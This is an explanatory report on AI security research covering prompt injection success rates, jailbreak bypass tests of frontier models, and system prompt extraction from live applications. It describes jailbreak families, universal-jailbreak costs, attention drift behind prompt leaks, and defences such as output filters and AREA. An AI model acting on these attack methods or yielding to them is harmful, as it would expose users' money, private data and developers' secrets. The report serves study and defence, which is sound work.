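An earlier contest on the same platform did include such attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a participant who posed as an ordinary user and, over several messages, got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. The contest mixed prompt injection with jailbreaks, so its results cover both.

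Gray Swan now runs the indirect injection contest regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026, with tasks meant to match what current models can do.

### What developers report

AI developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that one model's results can vary widely with the setting. As VentureBeat reported, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%.

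The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, in coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Anthropic released Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

OpenAI's figures also vary with how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker, and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that, on indirect attacks, Sol had a perfect robustness score of 1.000 when the injection came through connectors, which link it to outside services, but 0.910 when it came through function calls, which developers use to connect a model to their own tools.

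The gap between direct and indirect injection persisted in the next generation. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. If these scores are shares of attacks resisted, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. This is a problem for the bank, because its assistant has to read email from strangers, which can contain indirect injections.

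*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that the model withstood the other tests it faced, although PromptArmor has a commercial interest in having the toughest benchmark.

### Why a 1% success rate can matter

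Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. If *p* is the chance of success and *n* is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is 9.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100. On these assumptions, a criminal who sends fake invoices to 100 customers of the bank will probably succeed at least once, even though the assistant resists 99% of attacks.

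A perfect score can mislead for the same reason. If the true success rate on some task were 1.5%, 200 attempts in a row would still all fail about 5% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, however, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attack that fails once is likely to fail again, because the same model is reading much the same text. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% success rate per attempt. At that rate, eight independent attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success. In Anthropic's test it took about 200 attempts to reach that level, presumably because some tasks were easy to attack and almost every attack failed on others. Repeatedly attacking a single target may therefore help an attacker much less than the formula implies.

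However, the automated attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study learned from the defences' responses and became much more successful. By contrast, participants in the contest did not, as a group, become dramatically more efficient over the three weeks, since the ratio of successes to attempts stayed roughly constant for each model.

Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An average success rate of 1% may therefore mean that one text in a hundred works most of the time. An attacker who finds that text can send it to every customer whose assistant runs on the same model. For the bank, this is worse than every attack having a 1% chance of working, because many customers could lose money before anyone noticed the pattern.

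### Are newer models harder to inject?

In most tests that compare models from the same developer, the newer model does better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic reports a similar improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. The drop from 2.09% to 0.41% between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is especially useful evidence because the attacks were adaptive.

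Testing models on a fixed set of attacks can exaggerate progress. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their 2,679 attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But participants had developed some of those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest. Some of the difference probably reflects real improvement, but measuring how much would require new attacks developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

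Progress also varies by test. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. But across its wider tests of malicious attacks on agents, the company found Mythos 5 broadly comparable to two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

*INFUSE*, which analysed 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, found that greater capability didn't by itself make a model robust to injection. In the Gray Swan contest, models with higher scores on a test of scientific knowledge had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods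 matter more than capability. A bank that upgrades to a more capable model should therefore check the new model's injection results separately.

Some tests still find very high failure rates in recent models. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every frontier model failed most of them. Alice, the AI safety company behind the benchmark, has an interest in showing that models need protection. But Alice also built its test differently from developers' tests, which could explain much of the gap between its results and theirs.

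### Why rates from different tests can't be ranked

Ranking the models by the 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the 0.41% for Fable 5 and the 2.87% implied by GPT-6 Sol's indirect score would be misleading. In the Gray Swan contest, different ways of counting produced very different rates from the same data.

The first choice in calculating an attack success rate is the denominator. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of attempts. Counting scenarios instead of attempts makes an even larger difference. Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts but in 35% of scenarios.

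The success rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official rate is 8.5% because in nearly half of those cases its reply to the user failed the contest's second check, for instance by revealing what had happened. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who cares only about the action, as the bank might if the money is already gone.

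The tests also differ in the models' settings and the attackers' effort. The contest organisers turned off extended thinking for most models, although it seemed to help at least one resist attacks. Replayed attacks succeeded 35% of the time on Kimi K2 without thinking and 30% with it. Even within Nasr and colleagues' study, the results for different defences aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers tested each defence using the procedure from its original paper.

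A comparison is much more reliable when the same team runs the same test on both systems and changes one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method along these lines, based on a study of 14 models. Even then, the result holds only for the tasks and attackers in that test. In the contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use but 8.9% in ordinary tool use, so a test without computer use would have understated its vulnerability.

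### From the laboratory to a live product

Laboratory success rates describe what happens after an attack has reached the model, but on a live product the attacker first has to get it there. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark that uses simulated environments and fictional records, notes that attackers can plant content but can't control whether or when an agent reads it. Its attacks are also written for particular tools and records, so an attacker would have to redesign them for a real application. A thief who targets the bank's customers may not know which of them have linked their email, or what the payment tool requires.

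The product may also have protections that the test lacked. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a six-agent system designed to resemble one in production and attacked it in 14 ways. Of the injections, 31.2% succeeded, and four defences built into the system cut this to 4.2%. One of them gave each agent only the tools its role required, which completely stopped agents from gaining unauthorised access. These results cover Nandy's 14 types of attack, and an attacker who studied the defences first might succeed more often.

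Outsiders can't easily tell which protections a real product has. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* estimates that 83% of the defences claimed for AI agents can't be verified from public evidence. The company, which sells security testing, also found that 38% of the agents it assessed complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly catch them. If an injection makes such an agent send a payment, a later alert may help investigators but won't recover the money.

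Laboratory tests can also understate the danger. A live product may run on an older or cheaper model than the one in a developer's system card. Real attackers aren't limited to a single turn or a three-week contest. A large bank's assistant might read thousands of emails a day, so even a very low success rate could produce regular losses if criminals attacked often enough, and the tests don't measure how often they attack.

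Gray Swan has begun to narrow the gap with a three-week bug bounty on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. But a general-purpose harness lacks the bank's payment checks. To estimate its risk, the bank would have to have skilled attackers target a copy of its assistant with those checks in place, and count how often money would have reached the wrong account.

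## Controlled tests of safety filter bypass

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had bypassed the safeguards of every AI system it had tested. Doing so takes from minutes to many hours, depending on the model and the subject. In July 2026, researchers who tried 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques found no reliable bypass of two leading models. Such tests measure whether a general-purpose model will help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, so they are a poor guide to whether a clinic's assistant will follow the clinic's own rules.

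### What stands between a request and an answer

Suppose a clinic offers patients an assistant that runs on a commercial language model. The assistant books appointments and explains test results, but the clinic doesn't want it to recommend medicine doses. Three kinds of safeguard may limit what a patient can get from it.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. A user has bypassed this training if the model answers such a request anyway. The training probably doesn't cover ordinary questions about doses, which a general-purpose model is supposed to answer.

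The clinic's rule about doses is in the system prompt. A patient who gets the model to recommend a dose has bypassed that rule, even though the model's training doesn't forbid recommending one.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block whatever looks harmful. To bypass them, an attacker needs a request and an answer that the classifiers don't flag.

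An attacker may defeat one of these safeguards and still get nothing useful. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher shared apparent jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals doesn't disable its separate safeguards. The company added that some outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Outsiders can't easily check this reply, but it shows why a screenshot of a model discussing a forbidden subject is weak evidence of a complete bypass.

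Safeguards can also be too strict. A model that refused every request could not be jailbroken, but nobody would use it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that rewards models for both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. One of its five tests checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreak techniques.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that they would still block a harmful request that was slightly disguised. Anthropic calls this a safety margin.

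Much security work looks the same whether a defender or a criminal is doing it. For example, Anthropic wants the classifiers to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission. This differs from a crime in who does the work and who authorised it, and Anthropic doesn't yet have good enough controls to limit access to people it trusts. The hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this ambiguity by posing as a security firm.

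### Known families of bypass

Most publicly known bypasses belong to four families, which attackers often combine:

- In role-play, the user gives the model a character or a fictional setting in which its usual rules supposedly don't apply.
- Disguised wording changes the form of a request so that the safeguards don't recognise it.
- Gradual pressure spreads a request over several turns, so that no single message looks alarming.
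- In an automated search, a program tries many variations and keeps the ones that work.

Brodt and colleagues trace how jailbreaks developed. The earliest, in 2022, told the model to disregard its instructions. Role-play followed, and in 2023 researchers showed that automated search could find strings of text that worked on several models. The success rates from those years were measured on models that few companies still use.

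In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many for a developer to block one at a time.

### How long an expert needs

AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests to the same model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work published in December 2025, Davies contrasts them with one-off cases in which a model says something toxic. Someone who wants help with a complicated harmful project will have many questions and needs a technique that keeps producing accurate answers.

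By this standard, AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI also timed its experts' attacks on two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new technique. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

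Having to spend seven hours on a bypass may well stop someone with a passing interest, but it won't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. A long series of suspicious requests also gives the developer more chances to notice the account and ban it.

The improvement is uneven, though. Davies reports that bypasses took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have invested heavily in classifiers for biology, and a classifier built for one subject may not block harmful requests about another. AISI found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

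Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to protect. According to Davies, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. A user can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer. This is less of a concern when a hospital runs the model on its own servers, because patients can't alter that copy, but the hospital has to supply and maintain its own filters.

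AISI attributes most of the differences between systems to the developer's effort on safeguards rather than the model's capability, much as Dziemian and colleagues did for prompt injection. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update*, an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which synthesises research for governments, found that safeguards against misuse had improved but remained fragile against sophisticated attacks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says the 2026 edition also describes technical safeguards as improving but still possible to circumvent, with open-weight models especially susceptible.

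### What it costs to find a bypass

Timm and colleagues estimated the effort in dollars. In late June and July 2026, they tested flagship models from four companies through the companies' APIs, which let other software send requests to a model. They used 360 harmful requests on five subjects (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats). A program assembled 1,000 attacks by combining techniques at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

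FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), supplies the lower limit on cost for the two models that held out.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
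| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked reliably against Grok 4.5. The expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model, so someone who did could probably find more attacks that work. The expert's attacks and the random ones tended to succeed on the same models and subjects, which suggests that expertise mostly helped to exploit weaknesses that low-effort random search can find.

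An attacker can choose which model to use, so Fable 5's strong safeguards do little good if Grok 4.5 gives equally useful help for $58. A bank or clinic is in a different position because it chooses the model its users can reach.

Newer versions weren't always safer. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four subjects.

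The researchers used automated judges to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and checked the judges against human labels on 600 examples. The judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the test probably understates how often attacks worked.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are impressive, but they don't rule out a universal jailbreak. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Of 100 million possible combinations, that would be about 300,000 working attacks.

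Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which they consider particularly effective against the most robust models but too expensive to run at this scale. Such attacks defeated both jailbreak defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. FAR.AI therefore treats its test as a minimum standard and doesn't certify models that pass.

### Results for the newest models

Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt injection contests, publishes results for models soon after their release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, using both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. These are its figures for three models from November 2026:

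| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan's results don't show that GPT-6.2 Sol is less secure than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. Gray Swan counts each successful attempt, while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most of the requests in a subject. Gray Swan's attempts could succeed 3% of the time against a model that has no universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition. Gray Swan also draws its attacks from public contests, where people adapt to the models' responses.

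Gray Swan's latest contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 1,179 of them, about a quarter, successfully attacked a model at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests collect both prompt injections and jailbreaks, so these figures don't measure either alone.

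### How much a bypass gives the attacker

A bypass can work and still give an attacker very little. The best-known example began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

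Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and hadn't unlocked any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* likewise attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak that Anthropic has since addressed. Anthropic itself found that the bypass was minor, and it had an obvious interest in that finding, but anyone with access to the weaker models and the Amazon report could test the central claim.

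The episode led Anthropic to propose a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else, it would have been serious. Today the same output would score 0 because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

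In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar industry-wide rating. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities. Neither FAR.AI's counts nor Gray Swan's percentages include such a rating. AISI cautions that, in its own comparison, a model's compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

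### Which harm the tests measure

These tests all measure whether a general-purpose model gives dangerous help, mainly with weapons or cyberattacks. They don't measure whether an application built for a particular sector breaks its own rules, as the clinic's assistant would if it recommended a dose. Brodt and colleagues call both jailbreaking, since both involve a model doing what its training or instructions prohibit. But how well a model resists one is weak evidence of how well it resists the other.

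The clinic's rule may be much easier to break. Unless the clinic adds its own filter, the rule depends entirely on the system prompt, and a classifier for biological weapons won't flag a question about paracetamol. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers also aren't meant to catch ordinary fraud and scams, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some other subjects. A bank therefore can't infer from Fable 5's result in FAR.AI's test that its own assistant would refuse to write a fraud letter.

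A finished product is in some respects harder to attack. An API customer can usually write the system prompt and invent earlier turns of the conversation, but a patient who has only the clinic's chat window can't do either. Timm and colleagues' collection includes techniques that require such control.

A worried parent with no intent to attack the system could get around the clinic's rule by rephrasing a question about a child's fever several times until the assistant suggests a dose. If the dose is wrong for that child, the harm could be serious. A scale based on what an attacker gains would still rate the bypass at zero, because general advice about doses is easy to find.

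## System prompt leakage measured in live applications

In a June 2026 study of 1,200 live applications, researchers extracted the system prompts of 1,064, or 89%. This is the most direct evidence that any of the attacks in this report can be reproduced in production. But only about 17 of the leaked prompts contained access keys or similar secrets, and people disagree about whether the other leaks are vulnerabilities.

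### How to confirm a leak without seeing the prompt

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six platforms for building and sharing assistants: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category.

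The researchers attacked each application through its public interface. They collected extraction requests from public code repositories and used a program to send each request to each application 10 times, since a model's answers vary.

It is hard to tell whether the output is the real system prompt, since a model may make up instructions when asked for them. Where the researchers had a developer's contact details, they asked the developer to confirm the leak. Otherwise, the same request had to produce consistent content in at least 7 of 10 attempts. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and the application counted as leaking only if both agreed.

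Consistency is good evidence because made-up instructions would probably change between attempts, but it can't rule out a decoy that a developer planted. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers in total, so most of the 1,064 confirmations probably rely on consistency and the two reviewers.

The method could also miss real leaks. An application that disclosed its prompt in 3 of 10 attempts would count as safe unless its developer confirmed the leak, even though an attacker needs to succeed only once.

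Leakage rates on the six platforms ranged from 81.0% (162 of 200 applications) to 93.5% (187 of 200). Four of the platforms let developers add tools and workflows, while applications in the GPT Store and on Poe consist mostly of a system prompt. Rates were high on both kinds of platform, so adding tools doesn't seem to offer much protection.

These results come close to full reproducibility in production. The applications were live, most attempts reproduced the leaks that the researchers had confirmed, and all six platforms acknowledged the findings. However, to limit harm to developers and platforms, Yang and colleagues didn't publish the prompts or say which platform had which rate, so outsiders can't recheck an individual application.

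### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the leaked prompts by sensitivity. The application counts below are calculated from their percentages, and one application can appear in several rows.

| What the prompt exposed | Share of leaking applications | Number of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic, meaning the assistant's tasks and rules | 100% | 1,064 |
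| Workflow information, such as the names of tools and the inputs they take | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for defending the underlying model | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

The rows other than functional logic add up to 15.1%, so at least 84.9% of the leaking applications exposed only their functional logic. The share is higher if some applications exposed several kinds of sensitive information.

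Someone who has an assistant's functional logic can copy the assistant. This could be a serious loss for a developer whose product is little more than a well-written prompt, but it rarely harms the assistant's users.

Access secrets are more dangerous. For example, the developer of a popular travel planner had put the key for a mapping service in the system prompt so that the assistant could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service on the developer's account. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers. Access secrets also include private web addresses and system identifiers, so the number of applications that exposed a key an attacker could use right away may be lower than 17.

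The internal defence rules came mainly from one platform. They describe what the platform tells its model to refuse, which could help an attacker design a jailbreak that avoids those rules.

### Similar results from other studies

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, by Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), covers more applications but only one platform. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users adapt with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. The researchers drew a random 5% sample from a catalogue of 349,000 custom GPTs. Of the 16,717 GPTs in the sample, 14,904 were still accessible.

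An automated tool tried seven kinds of attack on each application, using prewritten messages. The study reports a leakage rate of 92.2% in its abstract and 92.9% in its body. Both figures fall within the range that Yang and colleagues found across six platforms. The agreement is reassuring because this study sampled a single store at random, while Yang and colleagues balanced their sample across several.

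Popular GPTs weren't reliably safer. The most effective of the seven attacks worked on more than 99% of the GPTs in the top 35% by popularity. But most of the sampled GPTs date from the first two months after OpenAI launched the feature in November 2023. Many of their creators were probably just trying it out and may never have gone back to improve their GPTs.

In Yang and colleagues' sample, 17 of 1,200 applications had exposed secrets. If the share were the same across the whole catalogue, nearly 5,000 custom GPTs would be exposing one. This estimate is rough because the share may differ between platforms, but it shows how a rare mistake can give attackers many targets when anyone can publish an assistant.

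In their November 2026 study, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested 363 models rather than finished products. They used OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk the model into revealing the code.

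The agent obtained the code from 296 models, or 82%. The researchers discarded 17 others, and 50 remained pending. Those 50 models haven't been shown to be secure, since a longer or more skilful attempt might still succeed.

Unlike the developers of real applications, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues explicitly told every model to protect the secret, so missing instructions can't explain the results. However, the catalogue includes many niche models, such as ones tuned for role-play, that a bank would be unlikely to choose. The code was also meaningless, and a model might guard something that looks like a password either more or less carefully.

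Large companies' products have leaked their system prompts too. In 2023, a prompt injection got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its system prompt, which included the chatbot's internal codename, "Sydney". Snapchat's My AI leaked its prompt the same year.

### Why telling the model to keep a secret often fails

About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked their system prompt had written instructions in the prompt not to disclose it. Some had also described the prompt as confidential.

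This figure doesn't show that such instructions are useless. Yang and colleagues couldn't read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, so they couldn't tell how many of those had similar instructions. About 553 applications with instructions leaked. Even in the most favourable case, where all 136 had them too, 80% of the 689 applications with instructions would have leaked.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues studied three small open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. As a model produces each token of its answer, it gives every earlier token in its context a weight, called attention. Tokens with more attention have more influence on what the model outputs next.

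The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 100 instructions against disclosure and 200 attacks, which gave 200,000 cases for each model. For each case they calculated how much attention went to the defensive instruction compared with the attack:

DAR = *A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂)

DAR stands for defense attention ratio. *A*₁ is the average attention on the tokens of the defensive instruction, and *A*₂ is the average attention on the tokens of the attacker's message. The ratio is 0.5 if both receive the same average attention, and close to 0 if the defensive instruction receives almost none.

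Successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones, and the difference was already present at the first token of the answer. Yang and colleagues call this shift of attention from the defensive instruction to the attacker's message "attention drift".

The drift was traced through the calculation that produces the attention weights. The model first scores each token by how closely it matches the upcoming output. That output will answer the user, so the user's words tend to match slightly better than a rule in the system prompt.

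A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises a fixed number (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes small leads larger. If one token scores 3 and another scores 2, a proportional split would give them 60% and 40% of the attention, but softmax gives them 73% and 27%. The rule against disclosure stays in the context, but it influences the answer less than the attacker's request does.

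This account fits the broader problem that a model has no separate place for instructions it must obey. But it doesn't prove that attention drift causes leaks. A model that is going to comply with a request will probably attend more to it, so the drift could be a result of compliance.

Yang and colleagues also built a defence, AREA, that directs attention back to the defensive instruction, and it greatly reduced leakage. They also trained AREA directly to make the model refuse extraction requests, which may explain some of the improvement, so the result is weaker evidence for their explanation than if AREA had only redirected attention.

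### What stronger protection costs

Yang and colleagues built LeakBench to test whether developers can protect a system prompt without making the assistant worse at its job. The benchmark contains 50 realistic system prompts, 200 attacks for each of three small models, and about 5,000 ordinary requests. Another language model scores how much of the prompt leaks and how useful the answers are, each from 1 to 10.

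Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first four rows cover the seven existing defences, and the last row is AREA.

| Defence | How it works | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four prompt-writing methods | Add text to the system prompt, such as a decoy prompt | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | Checks answers for statistical signs of a leak | 5.9 | 5.6 |
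| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt's words with learned numbers | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| SysVec | Replaces the prompt with learned numbers deeper inside the model | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| AREA | Keeps the prompt and adds learned numbers after the defensive instruction | 1.4 | 7.1 |

None of the seven existing defences combined low leakage with high usefulness. The prompt-writing methods kept the assistant useful but allowed a lot of leakage. PromptObfuscation and SysVec stopped almost all leakage but made the answers noticeably worse. PromptKeeper reduced leakage much more on the other two models, to about 2.5, but its usefulness score on those models fell to between 4 and 4.5.

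The loss of usefulness is a particular problem for applications with many rules. When Yang and colleagues tested PromptObfuscation on complete agents, it worked well for one that mainly had to play a character but substantially damaged one with a long list of complex rules. A clinic's assistant would be more like the second agent, and hiding its rule about medicine doses would make little sense if that caused the assistant to stop following the rule.

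AREA did much better at combining the two goals, though its own designers ran the comparison. It needs separate training for each system prompt. It was also designed for platform operators with access to the model's internals, so a bank that sends requests to another company's model couldn't add it in that form.

Yang and colleagues also tested AREA against adaptive attacks. In the hardest test, they chose which attacks to develop further by comparing the answers with the real prompt. AREA leaked more as this search went on, though mostly in paraphrase. A real attacker couldn't make that comparison without already having the prompt, so this test is closer to a worst case than to a realistic attack.

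Detectors for ordinary prompt injection don't work well against system prompt extraction. DataSentinel, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed, detected only 38.3% of the extraction requests in LeakBench. Someone can ask for a system prompt politely, without telling the model to ignore anything, so there may be no obvious sign of an attack.

#### Filtering the answers

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 test in which a system prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker sent 10 messages per round and used the responses to improve its next attempts. Both the attacker and the target ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off.

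Five common defences each failed when used alone. The attacker obtained all three secrets after 39 rounds when the application screened incoming messages, and after 49 when the system prompt prohibited disclosure. This took 84 rounds when the user's text was marked as data, 247 when the system prompt was given a higher stated priority, and 277 when the security rules were repeated at both ends of the prompt. In a shorter test of 25 rounds, the attacker did not obtain all three secrets against any of these defences, so a company that tested its application only briefly could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

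The remaining basic defence was an output filter, ordinary code that compared each answer with the system prompt and blocked answers containing any of the prompt's text. The researchers recorded no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each.

The experiment shows that the filter blocked exact copies, but not that it stopped every leak, because the scoring program also searched for exact matches. Both could have missed a paraphrase of the prompt or a secret disclosed in code. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

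Deep and colleagues also conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but when they combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks obtained fragments of the prompt. None scored high enough to have included one of the secrets. The combination might have failed in a longer test, but it held up much better than any single defence apart from the filter. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and they recommend the company in the paper for checking defences.

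Turning on the models' normal safety features didn't protect the secrets either. With no other defence in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all three, but its worst leak came only after 300 rounds. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

#### Watching the whole conversation

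An attacker can spread an attempt to extract the system prompt over many questions that each look harmless. Nayan and colleagues designed AdvGuard to compare each new question with the user's earlier ones, because a series of closely related questions may be an attempt to recover the prompt piece by piece.

In tests on multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard detected every attack and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of harmless traffic. At 3.4%, a busy bank would interrupt many honest customers. AdvGuard also can't connect questions from separate accounts, so a person or group might avoid detection by splitting questions across several accounts.

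### Whether a leak is a vulnerability

OWASP considers the fault to be keeping secrets in the prompt or relying on it to enforce rules, not the leak itself, as the example of the $5,000 limit showed. This makes the app store results harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues could see the rules in a leaked prompt but not whether other software enforced them. A prompt containing only functional logic could be harmless in one application and expose a serious weakness in another.

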